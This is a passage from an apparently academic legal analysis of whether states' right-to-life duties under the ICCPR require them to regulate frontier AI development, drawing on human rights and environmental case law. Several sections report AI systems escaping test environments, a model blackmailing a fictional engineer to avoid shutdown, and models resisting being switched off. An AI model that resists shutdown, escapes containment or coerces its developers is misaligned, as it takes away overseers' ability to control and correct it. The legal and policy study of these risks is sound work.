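The Committee found violations of the rights to life, to privacy, family and home, and to an effective remedy, according to ESCR-Net's *Portillo Cáceres and Others v. Paraguay*. It considered the spraying a reasonably foreseeable threat to life because it had already damaged crops, farm animals and fruit trees, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Recognizes Environmental Harm as Rights Violation* (2019). The Committee had not previously addressed a state's duty to protect people from environmental degradation under the rights to life and to family life, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Human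 Rights and the Environment*. It drew on European, African and Inter-American decisions, which shows that cases under other treaties can influence how it interprets the Covenant.

Nobody had proved that pesticides killed Portillo Cáceres. Prosecutors asked for an autopsy four times, but no one performed it. ESCR-Net's *Portillo Cáceres and Others v. Paraguay* explains that the Committee treated the family's account as well founded because Paraguay offered nothing to refute it. A state that fails to investigate cannot easily benefit from the resulting lack of evidence.

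The surviving relatives also succeeded under article 6, so the rule that a state can violate the article without anyone dying applies to the regulation of companies as well as to shootings. But the relatives had been poisoned and had watched their animals and trees die, while someone complaining about a future AI catastrophe would have no physical damage of that kind to show.

### What a state has to have in place

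In Öneryıldız, the European Court of Human Rights set out what an adequate system requires. Regulations must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and must compel the people involved to take practical steps to protect the public. They must also suit the special features of the activity and the level of risk to life. The Court also included public information, procedures for finding faults and errors, and an effective response when people die. One can draw much the same list from General Comment 36 and the failures in Paraguay.

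**Licensing and operating rules.** Turkey and Paraguay both had safety rules and lost because nobody enforced them. A state with no rules would be no better off, since the Court treats a legal framework as the state's primary duty. But a complaint against it would be harder to argue. The residents of Yerutí could show that the soybeans began closer than the 100 metres the rules required. In a country with no safety rules for frontier AI, a complainant would first have to establish what a reasonable rule would have been.

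**Supervision.** Dividing responsibility among several bodies did not excuse Turkey or Paraguay. In Ümraniye, Turkey, several authorities knew about the methane and spent two years opposing one another in court. In Paraguay, the agriculture ministry blamed three other agencies, one of which did not answer the court's request for a report. Governments that spread AI policy across ministries for industry, defence and technology would likewise not be excused if none of those ministries checked on the developers.

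**Public information.** Turkey could not show that it had told the residents anything about the risk. The Court also held that telling them would not have been enough, because practical measures were needed to protect them from the danger. By analogy, a law that only required AI companies to publish their safety policies would help a state show that it had met its duty to protect life, but would not be sufficient by itself.

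**Investigation.** When people die, the state must investigate promptly, independently and on its own initiative. Turkish police were at the site the same day, and a prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry two days later. But the trial dealt only with negligence in office, not with the deaths, and two mayors received suspended fines of about 9.70 euros each. The Court found that this was a separate violation. It also found that Russia had breached the duty to investigate, because its authorities examined the immediate cause of Budayev's death but not their own failure to protect the town.

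A state's duty is less clear when an accident nearly happens. Under paragraph 27 of General Comment 36, a state must investigate when someone's use of potentially lethal force created a serious risk to life, even if nobody died. An AI model that escapes a test environment and harms nobody does not fit that description. The European Court's demand for procedures to identify shortcomings is a better basis for requiring AI companies to report such incidents, though it comes from the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the ICCPR.

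**Remedy.** Victims are entitled to full reparation, and the state must take steps to prevent a repetition (paragraph 28). Money alone may not be enough. Turkish courts had awarded Öneryıldız compensation, which he had not received, and the Strasbourg judges held that the award, even if paid, could not make up for the failure to hold officials to account. The family in Yerutí won an order that would have protected them, but nobody carried it out.

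For AI, reparation may be the weakest part of the list. A company that caused millions of deaths could not compensate the survivors, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim compensation. The closer a danger comes to this scale, the more the state's duty depends on what it does beforehand.

### What UN bodies have said about AI

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote on 7 July 2025. The High Commissioner for Human Rights followed it with a study of states' obligations on AI (A/HRC/62/33). His office (OHCHR) published the study on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

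The study is mainly about due diligence, which has two meanings in this field. For companies, human rights due diligence is a process of identifying, preventing and accounting for the harm they may do. For states, due diligence is the legal standard of conduct that Paraguay failed to meet. The High Commissioner concentrated on the state's obligation, as García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, and argued that the standard is old and needs no special version for AI. He traced it to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States, and to the Corfu Channel case, which held Albania liable for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters.

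He also relied on a 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, in which the Inter-American Court described an enhanced form of due diligence that includes risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy. The High Commissioner applied this standard to AI, arguing that opaque systems operating on a large scale and across many countries call for more care from states. His reasoning is sound, but it extends the law, since the court's opinion concerned the climate.

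Catastrophic risk does not appear to be among the study's main subjects. *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists discrimination, unlawful surveillance, privacy violations, automated denial of public services, biased decisions, and harm from military or security uses. CADE's longer summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, adds that when governments use AI in areas such as policing or defence, its decisions can "in some cases" affect life and physical integrity. Neither these summaries nor those by García Salamanca and the Padova centre mention human extinction, loss of control or AI-assisted mass killing. The four summaries may have left out a passing reference, but they are unlikely to have all missed a central theme.

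Much of what the High Commissioner recommended would still suit a catastrophic risk. CADE lists independent audits, monitoring of systems in real use, and regulators with powers to investigate and enforce. States should regulate private companies throughout the supply chain, including AI developers. These recommendations resemble the licensing and supervision that the European Court required for a rubbish tip. They are also much more specific than General Comment 36, though less authoritative.

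As a precaution, the High Commissioner wanted states to refrain from deploying an AI system, or to prohibit its use, where they cannot adequately assess or reduce its risks. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, his examples were law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications. The state itself is the user in most of these, so the advice mainly restricts governments' own use of AI. Forbidding a company to build a system would be a bigger step. The same reasoning could support it, because a danger that arises during training would exist before anyone deployed the model, but this would be an argument by analogy from the study.

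Other UN texts also leave this gap. In 2025 the UN's working group on business and human rights addressed how states and businesses buy and deploy AI in document A/HRC/59/53. An earlier UN text on new digital technologies listed the right to life first among the rights at risk but did not explain how the technologies might kill. High Commissioner Volker Türk has come closer to addressing the problem by calling for mandatory human rights due diligence in the design and development of AI as well as its deployment, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. He warned the Council about existential risk in September 2026, nearly three months after his office published the study.

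García Salamanca draws a stronger conclusion from the study than the law under article 6 supports. He argues that the precautionary principle, combined with a duty triggered by what states ought to know, in effect requires states to prove that an AI system is safe to deploy. If so, a resident who feared an AI catastrophe would have little to prove. General Comment 36 contains no such rule. In the Paraguayan case, the burden of proof shifted to the state only after the family had presented evidence of a contaminated well, years of complaints and a court order that officials had ignored.

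## Is an AI catastrophe a reasonably foreseeable threat to life?

A resident who complains that a government has not regulated AI companies must first show that the danger was reasonably foreseeable. Only then does the government's response matter. The closest decisions concern an armed schoolteacher, islands losing land to the sea and toxic waste buried by criminals, and they do not all use the same threshold.

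### Foreseeable or immediate?

The European Court's strictest threshold comes from Osman v. United Kingdom, in which a teacher shot a pupil and killed the pupil's father. A state fails in its duty only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not do what they reasonably could. The family's claim failed that test. A complaint about a future AI catastrophe probably would too, because nobody can name the victims in advance or say when the danger will arrive.

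But a risk can be "immediate" well before it causes harm. In Öneryıldız, the Court found a real and immediate risk to people living near the rubbish tip, although the methane exploded almost two years after the experts' warning. The gas was already there and could have exploded on any day. An AI model that could already help someone start a pandemic would resemble the methane, but a model that nobody has built yet would not. The Court has also accepted that a state may owe protection to the public at large, for instance when it lets dangerous prisoners out on leave.

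In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee cited Osman in support of the state's duty of due diligence, but it extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and did not require them to be immediate. The omission looks deliberate, because the same document requires an imminent threat before police may use potentially lethal force. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a threat to life need not be imminent to trigger the duty, and the text supports them. They also attribute to General Comment 36 a second test, a "real risk of irreparable harm", but this does not help their argument, because the test belongs to deportation cases, where the Committee sets a high threshold.

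The word "reasonably" must exclude something, because almost any disaster is foreseeable to someone with enough imagination. It is most naturally read as limiting foreseeable threats to those a competent government should expect from the information it has or could easily get. A dam's collapse is reasonably foreseeable if engineers have reported cracks, even if they cannot give a date, but not if a novelist has merely imagined it. The dispute over AI is largely about whether the warnings rest more on evidence, as the engineers' report does, or on imagination.

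### Threats ten to fifteen years away

The Committee has twice considered a danger that the complainants said was 10 to 15 years away, and it found no violation of the right to life in either case. Druzin and colleagues cite the second case to show that distant threats count, but they do not mention its outcome.

The UN Human Rights Committee decided the first case, Teitiota v. New Zealand, in *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020). Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a Pacific country whose islands rise no more than three metres above the sea. New Zealand deported him there in September 2015. He complained that this put his life at risk, because salt water was ruining wells and crops on the island of Tarawa and people were dying in fights over the remaining land. A New Zealand tribunal had believed everything he said but rejected his claim. It found no evidence that he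 would be unable to get drinking water or grow food, and he had never been involved in a land dispute.

The Committee accepted that the rising sea was likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable. But it thought 10 to 15 years could be enough time for Kiribati, with international help, to protect or move its people, and it noted that the government was already adapting. It also warned that life in a country facing submersion might become incompatible with the right to life with dignity well before the water covered it. Two members dissented, including Vasilka Sancin, who has also written about AI and the right to life.

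Teitiota is weaker authority against an AI complaint than it first appears. New Zealand had not caused the danger in Kiribati, and the Committee asked only whether New Zealand's assessment was clearly arbitrary, manifestly wrong or a denial of justice. Someone resisting deportation must also normally show personal risk, not just bad conditions that everyone in the country shares. A complaint against the state where an AI company operates would challenge that state's own failure to regulate, so the Committee would have less reason to defer.

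Daniel Billy v. Australia, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in July 2022, is closer for that reason. The complainants lived on low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, and objected to Australia's own failure to cut emissions and build defences. Australia argued that article 6 did not oblige it to prevent foreseeable deaths from climate change. The Committee rejected this and held that threats to life may include the effects of climate change.

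The islanders still lost under article 6. They had described floods, dying crops and vanishing marine life, but had not shown harm to their own health or "a real and reasonably foreseeable risk" of physical danger. The Committee also repeated its point about the time available for protective measures, which Australia was already taking. It had finished a sea wall more than a kilometre long on the island of Boigu and planned to complete work on three other islands by 2023. But the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home, private life and family and their right to enjoy their culture as a minority, partly because it had never explained why the sea walls took so long.

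The Committee's members disagreed about this. Duncan Laki Muhumuza thought Australia had violated the right to life and relied on the Urgenda case, in which a Dutch appeal court called climate change "a real and imminent threat". Hernán Quezada Cabrera also found a violation, because the islanders were already losing the conditions for a life with dignity. Carlos Gómez Martínez found no violation of any right. He asked how the Committee could find the sea walls insufficient under two other articles when it was unable to do so under article 6. His objection was fair, and the Committee did not answer it in its text.

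Distance in time did not by itself defeat the complaint in either case. The Committee reasoned that someone could still act before the harm came and that the governments concerned were acting. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog interprets the passage in Billy as something of a warning to states. A government that had ten years to act and did nothing could hardly rely on that passage.

The two cases also differ from AI in a way that Druzin and colleagues do not discuss. Nobody seriously doubted that the sea would rise, so the argument was about when it would rise and what could be done first. Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all, but if it does, it might come quickly. Druzin and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system goes from less than human intelligence to far above it within months or even minutes, though they concede that improvement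 might instead slow down and stop. Such a rapid rise would leave no time for the acts on which the Committee relied. The Committee's reasoning therefore suits a danger that grows gradually and in public, and it would offer a government much less protection if the danger might become irreversible before anyone noticed it.

### When the science is uncertain

The European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is a more helpful case for someone worried about AI. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, that became known as the Terra dei Fuochi (land of fires). The area covers 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Residents complained that the state had known for years and had not protected them.

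Italy did not dispute that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous. It argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and a disease in any particular applicant, and that without such proof it had no duty to protect that person's life.

The Court disagreed and found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life. It accepted that the risk was also imminent, because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in places that the government had listed as polluted. They did not have to prove that a particular substance had caused a particular illness. The Court took a precautionary approach and held that uncertainty about the effects on one person did not remove the state's duty when the general risk had been known for so long. One of the most important parts of that duty was to investigate the danger and find out how serious it was.

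According to the academic blog Strasbourg Observers, this was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life. The Court reached that finding by borrowing standards on due diligence and causation from its earlier cases on private and family life, where violations had been easier to prove.

Cannavacciuolo helps with uncertainty about whom a known danger has harmed, since everyone agreed that the waste was dangerous. In a complaint about AI, the government would deny the general danger itself. A closer comparison would be a factory releasing a new chemical that some toxicologists thought lethal and others thought harmless, and the judgment does not settle that case.

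The Italian case does show that a state may have a duty to investigate even when it knows little. The authorities had information about illegal dumping from the early 1990s and later about rising rates of cancer and death. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the Court thought this raised "credible prima facie concerns" about potentially life-threatening effects. Prima facie means at first sight, before the evidence has been fully tested. Much of Italy's failure was that it did not test the evidence. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a government cannot defend itself by saying it lacked evidence that it never tried to collect. It would at least have to examine the most capable models or require someone independent to do so.

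### The argument from precaution

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that uncertainty should not excuse states at all. They reason that precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states even without a treaty on the subject, and that human rights bodies have made it part of the right to life.

Druzin and colleagues begin their case for the first claim with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under its Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm may not postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment just because the science is uncertain. Treaties on the ozone layer, climate, biodiversity and chemicals contain similar ideas, and World Trade Organization rules let states adopt provisional food-safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. European Union courts have extended precaution from the environment to public health and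 consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues add that environmental law was always partly about people. The Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns, and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 linked the environment to the right to life.

This shows that precaution has spread, but not that it binds every state on every subject, and the article's footnotes contain good evidence that it does not. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006, a WTO panel noted that lawyers were still debating whether it was a general principle at all. Even the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who reads the principle as a firm duty, thought that in general international law it covered only the environment.

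In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting the rules that protect the climate, including the duty to prevent significant environmental harm. That gives precaution more authority than it had when the WTO bodies wrote. But the Court was interpreting existing environmental duties, and it did not create a separate duty to take precautions against every dangerous technology.

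Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. A modest version only permits a state to act on uncertain evidence. The WTO accepted something like this in a dispute over asbestos, when it held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. This version would give a state a defence for restricting AI but would not require it to act. A more demanding version obliges the state to act. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea supported this version in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, which linked precaution to due diligence and held that a state would breach its duty if it ignored "plausible indications of potential risks".

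The most demanding version of the precautionary principle would prohibit an activity until its backers prove it safe. Druzin and colleagues think it logical to place that burden on AI developers, who have most of the information, but admit that this version lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might be relevant but did not, for that reason alone, reverse the burden of proof. García Salamanca's similar claim about the UN High Commissioner's study faces the same difficulty.

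The claim that the right to life has come to include the precautionary principle is strong for environmental harm and weak elsewhere. General Comment 36 endorses the precautionary approach in paragraph 62, which is about environmental harm. Its only other mention of precaution, in paragraph 64, concerns the separate idea that armed forces must take care to spare civilians. The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion, also cited for the claim, was about environmental damage. In Tătar v. Romania, the European Court did refer to the precautionary principle, but the case concerned industrial risks and the right to private and family life. Öneryıldız was a right-to-life case, but the Court did not need the precautionary principle to find against Turkey, which had ignored a danger that experts had already confirmed at the site.

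To extend these cases to AI, Druzin and colleagues rely on the principle that courts should interpret rights so that they are effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, who said that intervening at the last minute is not enough and that states must deal with the causes of a violation. His remark fits AI well, especially if a catastrophe could not be reversed. But the principle only supports a generous reading of an existing duty, and does not establish how much evidence a court should require. A government could also reply that this reasoning would turn every feared technology into a human rights violation.

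The conclusion therefore goes further than the cited authorities support. A narrower argument would hold even if precaution is not a general principle of international law. Article 6 already requires due diligence, and a diligent government does not ignore plausible signs of mass death merely because scientists disagree about them. The seabed opinion and Cannavacciuolo both support this by analogy. Under this argument, a state would have to investigate and then respond to what it finds, but the argument would not by itself prove that the state had to license or stop frontier AI.

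### What governments already know

In September 2023, the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A US government plan for AI research, updated the same year, included existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) in its list of long-term risks. Some advocates of regulation argue that such statements show the threat is reasonably foreseeable, because a government that has written down a danger cannot later call it unforeseeable.

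The argument has some support in the cases. Italy lost in Cannavacciuolo partly because its own parliamentary commissions had been reporting on the waste since 1996. In Turkey, the prime minister's office had urged local authorities to deal with the methane. Official documents can prove that a government knew of a warning.

Such official statements are weaker evidence that the warning was right. The report on the Ümraniye tip identified a site, a gas, the houses in danger and the missing equipment, while one sentence in a research plan identifies none of these. The phrase "existential risk" also covers more than death, although most officials who use it probably have deaths in mind. Also, if a government became liable by mentioning a risk, its lawyers would soon stop officials from mentioning it. The test has to be what the state ought to have known, so that it gains nothing by staying silent.

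Volker Türk (2026) gave a more recent and slightly more specific warning in *HRC 63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He called for countries that host AI or belong to its supply chain to agree on red lines, with independent verification, and for an all-out effort to guarantee safety "before it is too late".

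Türk named no company or incident in the speech, but both behaviours have a basis in company reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed models that got out of a test environment. The blackmail is weaker evidence, because the model in Anthropic's 2025 report was acting in an invented scenario and its target was a fictional engineer. That shows what a model might do if it had the opportunity, not that it has threatened a real person. Türk claimed only that advanced AI "could" pose an existential risk. He did not say how likely that was, which a tribunal would want to know.

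The companies' own warnings are harder for a government to dismiss, because a business rarely gains by telling regulators that its product might kill everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are among the industry leaders who have expressed such fears. Sceptics reply that describing a product as enormously powerful is also good advertising. That suspicion is reasonable about speeches, but it would be less convincing if a company acted on its warnings against its commercial interests. If a developer stopped training its most capable models for several weeks because one had escaped a test environment, for example, publicity would be an unlikely motive.

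A complainant could cite such a pause as evidence that the developer took the danger seriously. A government could cite it as the sort of intervening act the Committee had in mind in Billy, because the developer would have noticed the problem and stopped. But the developer would have been free to continue, and the Committee in Billy was considering measures by the state. A government that relied on a voluntary pause would need to explain why it expected the next developer to stop as well.

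### Does expert disagreement defeat foreseeability?

Opponents of regulation rely heavily on the lack of expert consensus. They argue that a government can hardly have a duty to foresee a danger if experts cannot agree that it exists. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not, regulators should wait until they know more before regulating those risks. When California considered a bill on catastrophic harm from AI in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it would make developers engage in "speculative fiction".

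Druzin and colleagues report that more than a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, but the source they cite for probabilities is a separate survey by AI Impacts, a research group. A researcher can agree that a catastrophe could happen without giving it a one-in-ten chance.

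AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at about 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. These estimates are rough because they varied so much with the wording, building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting, and the respondents had not seen the models of 2026. The question also combined death with loss of power, and only death clearly falls under article 6.

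Even so, most of the disagreement in the surveys is about whether the chance of catastrophe is small or substantial, rather than whether there is any danger. If engineers' estimates of the chance that a dam would fail ranged from 1% to 20%, the failure would still be foreseeable. McGinnis's argument is stronger against a particular regulation, whose benefits may not justify its costs, than against the duty to take the danger seriously. Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts that it is legitimate when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can calculate its probability.

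It is less clear whether a very grave danger counts as reasonably foreseeable at a lower probability than an ordinary one. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of eighty million, but General Comment 36 contains no such calculation. In Billy, the Committee member Gentian Zyberi argued in a separate opinion that a state's due diligence should be relative to the risk at stake. His argument concerns how much care a state must take once the duty exists, not how probable the harm must be for the duty to begin. A complainant can fairly argue that what is "reasonably" foreseeable depends partly on gravity, because a reasonable person worries about a small chance of disaster, but the Committee would be making new law if it agreed.

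### Misuse and loss of control

A complaint would have a much better chance if it treated misuse and loss of control separately. Druzin and colleagues focus on loss of control of a superintelligent system, which is the hardest danger to prove.

States have already accepted most of the steps by which AI misuse could lead to catastrophe. General Comment 36 requires them to protect people against reasonably foreseen killings by terrorist groups, and to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to non-state actors. Predicting that a terrorist group might want a pathogen requires no theory of machine intelligence. The remaining dispute is over whether an AI model would give such a group substantial help that it could not get from textbooks or the internet.

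Governments can test that step. They can give untrained people a set of laboratory problems, let half of the people use the model, and compare the results. Some companies already run such tests before they release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer's own inability to rule out the danger does not prove that a model would succeed, but it is more than speculation, and it is close to the "credible prima facie concerns" that were enough in Italy. By the end of 2026, mass killing with the help of AI is very probably a reasonably foreseeable threat, and a government that had never looked into it would be in a weak legal position.

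Loss of control is harder to establish as a foreseeable threat because it requires more steps. A model has to pursue something its operators do not want, avoid or resist being switched off, and then gain the means to kill people on a large scale. Druzin and colleagues explain that a capable system might resist because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns the system off. Resistance could therefore arise without malice or consciousness. The mechanism is coherent, and the escapes from test environments are evidence for its early stages.

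The later stages are still supported mainly by argument. No one has seen a model keep itself running against determined opposition, let alone cause mass death by doing so, and the 2026 safety report records wide disagreement among its experts about how likely that is. A government could argue that each further step is uncertain and that the probabilities multiply, so that if three steps each had a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three would be less than 1%. The complainant would answer that the steps are not independent, because a model capable of the first may well be capable of the others, and that waiting to observe the last step would defeat the purpose of a duty to prevent deaths.

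On present evidence, the complainant has the stronger argument that the state must investigate. Models have already escaped the environments their developers meant to keep them in, and the developers say that worse may follow, so a state that refuses to find out more is not being diligent. It is much less clear whether loss of control is foreseeable enough to require expensive restrictions. A tribunal that followed Billy would probably first ask what the government was doing with the time it had.

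## Could a state justify allowing frontier AI development to continue?

A government that lets companies build increasingly capable AI does not restrict anyone's speech, movement or assembly, so it has no such limitation to justify under the Siracusa Principles. It also cannot use the Principles to justify limiting the right to life, because Article 6 of the Covenant has no clause permitting limitations, and paragraph 1 of the Principles, in the UN Economic and Social Council copy, allows only limitations contained in the Covenant.

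The Covenant makes more sense if permitting something dangerous raises a different question from restricting a right. If exposing people to a risk of death limited their right to life in the way a curfew limits freedom of movement, every such exposure would be unlawful, because article 6 permits no limitations. A state could then allow neither motorcycles nor surgery.

Opponents of AI therefore cannot win merely by showing that the government had a safer option, as the editor of a banned newspaper could by pointing to a milder measure. The government cannot simply name a legitimate aim such as economic growth, because article 6 has no list of aims that excuse a loss of life. It cannot invoke national survival either, because the right to life allows no derogation.

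The legal test that does apply depends on who builds the system.

### When the state builds it

If a defence ministry or state laboratory trains the model, the duty to respect life applies, and any resulting deaths would breach it if they were arbitrary. Paragraph 12 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 defines arbitrariness broadly to cover injustice, unpredictability and a lack of due process, as well as "elements of reasonableness, necessity and proportionality". A killing can therefore be arbitrary even if national law authorises it. Druzin and colleagues reduce the Committee's decisions to three grounds for finding a death arbitrary: the state had no legal basis, the harm was disproportionate to the state's aim, or the state had less harmful means available.

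Necessity and proportionality thus apply to a state's own dangerous conduct as well as to its restrictions. Suppose a ministry trains a model to break into enemy computer networks, the model escapes its control, and patients die when it shuts down hospitals. A tribunal would ask whether any law authorised the project, whether the ministry could have trained the model on machines with no outside connection, and whether the military advantage was worth the danger. A ministry that had skipped an easy precaution would probably lose because it failed the necessity test, even if it passed the other two.

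The arbitrariness test is hard to apply to research, though, because most of the Committee's examples involve police, soldiers or executioners. The Committee's strictest rule allows a state to take life intentionally only to protect life from an imminent threat, so it does not cover accidents. A state can still violate article 6 by causing unintended deaths, or before anyone has died, but General Comment 36 gives no example of a research programme that violated it before harming anyone.

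The state also remains responsible when it authorises a private body to use potentially lethal force, and it must strictly limit that body's powers (paragraph 15). This rule would cover a company that operated an AI weapon for an army, but not one that sold the army a general-purpose model for writing reports. A government grant to the second company would probably not change that, because under general international law a state is responsible for a company's conduct mainly when it directs or controls that conduct.

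### When a company builds it

For private projects, the test is due diligence. The government has to show that it took reasonable measures, such as licensing and supervision, against foreseeable risks. It does not have to prove that frontier AI is worth its risks. A state could pass this test while allowing development to continue, and courts have accepted similar arguments about other technologies.

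In August 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a new type of nuclear plant. The ruling's headnotes, in a translation published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, give a clear judicial defence of permitting a dangerous technology. The court held that requiring rules to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and could prevent the state from approving any technology. An assessment based on "practical reason" was enough, and all citizens had to bear the remaining uncertainty. Where the facts were uncertain, the choice belonged to the legislature and government, and judges should not replace it with their own.

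A government that wanted to allow frontier AI could quote almost all of this, except that the German legislature had already put nuclear power under a licensing law. The court praised that law because its safety standard could adapt to new knowledge and so helped to achieve the best possible protection. German citizens were bearing only the risk that remained after those precautions, whereas a state with no licensing law for AI would be asking its citizens to bear the whole risk.

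The court also attached the condition that new and unexpected developments may oblige the legislature to re-examine its policy, according to the excerpt published by the University of Texas School of Law. It reassured the judges that Kalkar was only a prototype, meant to inform a decision on large-scale use that would come in the 1990s at the earliest. Frontier AI has no such interval between experiment and mass use, because a company can release a model to millions of people within months of training it. If a model can escape during training, it may be dangerous even before release.

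Thirty years later, a German woman brought a complaint based on the right to life because she feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator outside Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*, she argued that Germany, as a member of the organisation running the collider, had to get the energy of the experiments limited to a "harmless amount". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected the complaint because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that she could not coherently explain how the disaster would happen, and that the court noted an overwhelming scientific opinion that the experiments were safe. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to stop the launch in 2008, though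 Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that it had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life.

These decisions show that a court will not make a government answer every prediction of catastrophe. They help a state much less against a complaint about AI, because researchers have described how people could lose control of an AI system, and no overwhelming majority of them considers the danger negligible. A complainant who could show this ought to get a hearing, but would still have to identify a reasonable measure that the state had failed to take.

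### New drugs, autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction

General Comment 36 does not mention frontier AI, but in it the UN Human Rights Committee takes very different approaches to three other technologies that can kill.

The Committee was most lenient about medicine. It said that protocols for administering new drugs must have a basis in law and effective institutional safeguards against arbitrary deprivation of life (paragraph 16), but it did not ask states to keep new drugs off the market until they were free of risk. The requirement appears in a single sentence of a paragraph mostly about the death penalty, so it cannot support an elaborate theory. It does show that a state may permit an activity that will foreseeably kill some people if the state regulates the activity properly.

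The Committee takes the opposite starting point for autonomous weapons. It says states should not develop and operate them until their use has been shown to be lawful (paragraph 65), so uncertainty counts against the weapons. One of its reasons is the difficulty of deciding who is legally responsible for what such a weapon does.

States cannot justify weapons of mass destruction in this way. Threatening to use them, or using them, is incompatible with respect for the right to life, and states must refrain from developing, testing or stockpiling them, in accordance with their international obligations (paragraph 66).

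A commercial AI model is closest to a new drug, since people make both for their benefits and both can have lethal side effects. The comparison supports testing before release, but it understates the risk from AI. A drug that fails in trials harms a small number of patients who agreed to take part, while a model that escaped human control could harm people who had never heard of it. The Committee's concern about legal responsibility also applies to AI systems that act without supervision. A state could correctly object that paragraph 65 uses "should" and concerns weapons, so extending it to civilian AI would be an argument by analogy.

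Paragraph 66 would apply directly, rather than by analogy, if tests showed that a model gave substantial help to people trying to make a biological weapon. It requires states to take "all necessary measures" to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, whereas their ordinary duty concerning private threats is to take reasonable measures. A government that let a company release such a model without safeguards would have to meet this higher standard. That permission would be harder to defend than any other a state might give an AI company.

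### Borrowing the Siracusa criteria

No treaty requires a state to show a legitimate aim, a real need and the lack of any safer way to achieve that aim before it permits a private activity, and a tribunal that imposed this test would be making new law. But some people will find due diligence too forgiving. They may think, by ethical analogy with the Siracusa Principles, that a government which lets a company endanger everyone should have to justify the danger as fully as it would justify a curfew.

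The analogy is still useful because it puts the burden of explanation on those who create the risk. Druzin and colleagues point to a similar requirement in the 1992 convention protecting the north-east Atlantic. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report scientific studies showing that this would not endanger human health or marine life.

The least restrictive option under the Siracusa test has no exact counterpart for AI development, since both allowing and halting it may lead to deaths. A government considering a ban on a protest can leave the right to assemble intact by not imposing the ban. If it halts AI development, however, people will go on dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether a less risky route would give the same benefit, and this question applies to each of the usual defences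 of AI development.

### Lives that AI could save

The most serious defence of AI development is based on the right to life. In General Comment 36, the Committee said that states should address life-threatening diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria (paragraph 26). Druzin and colleagues note that the UN agency UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect life and health. A government that cites future cures is therefore relying on more than commercial gain.

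Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument as far as it will go. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately would then raise average life expectancy if

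(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

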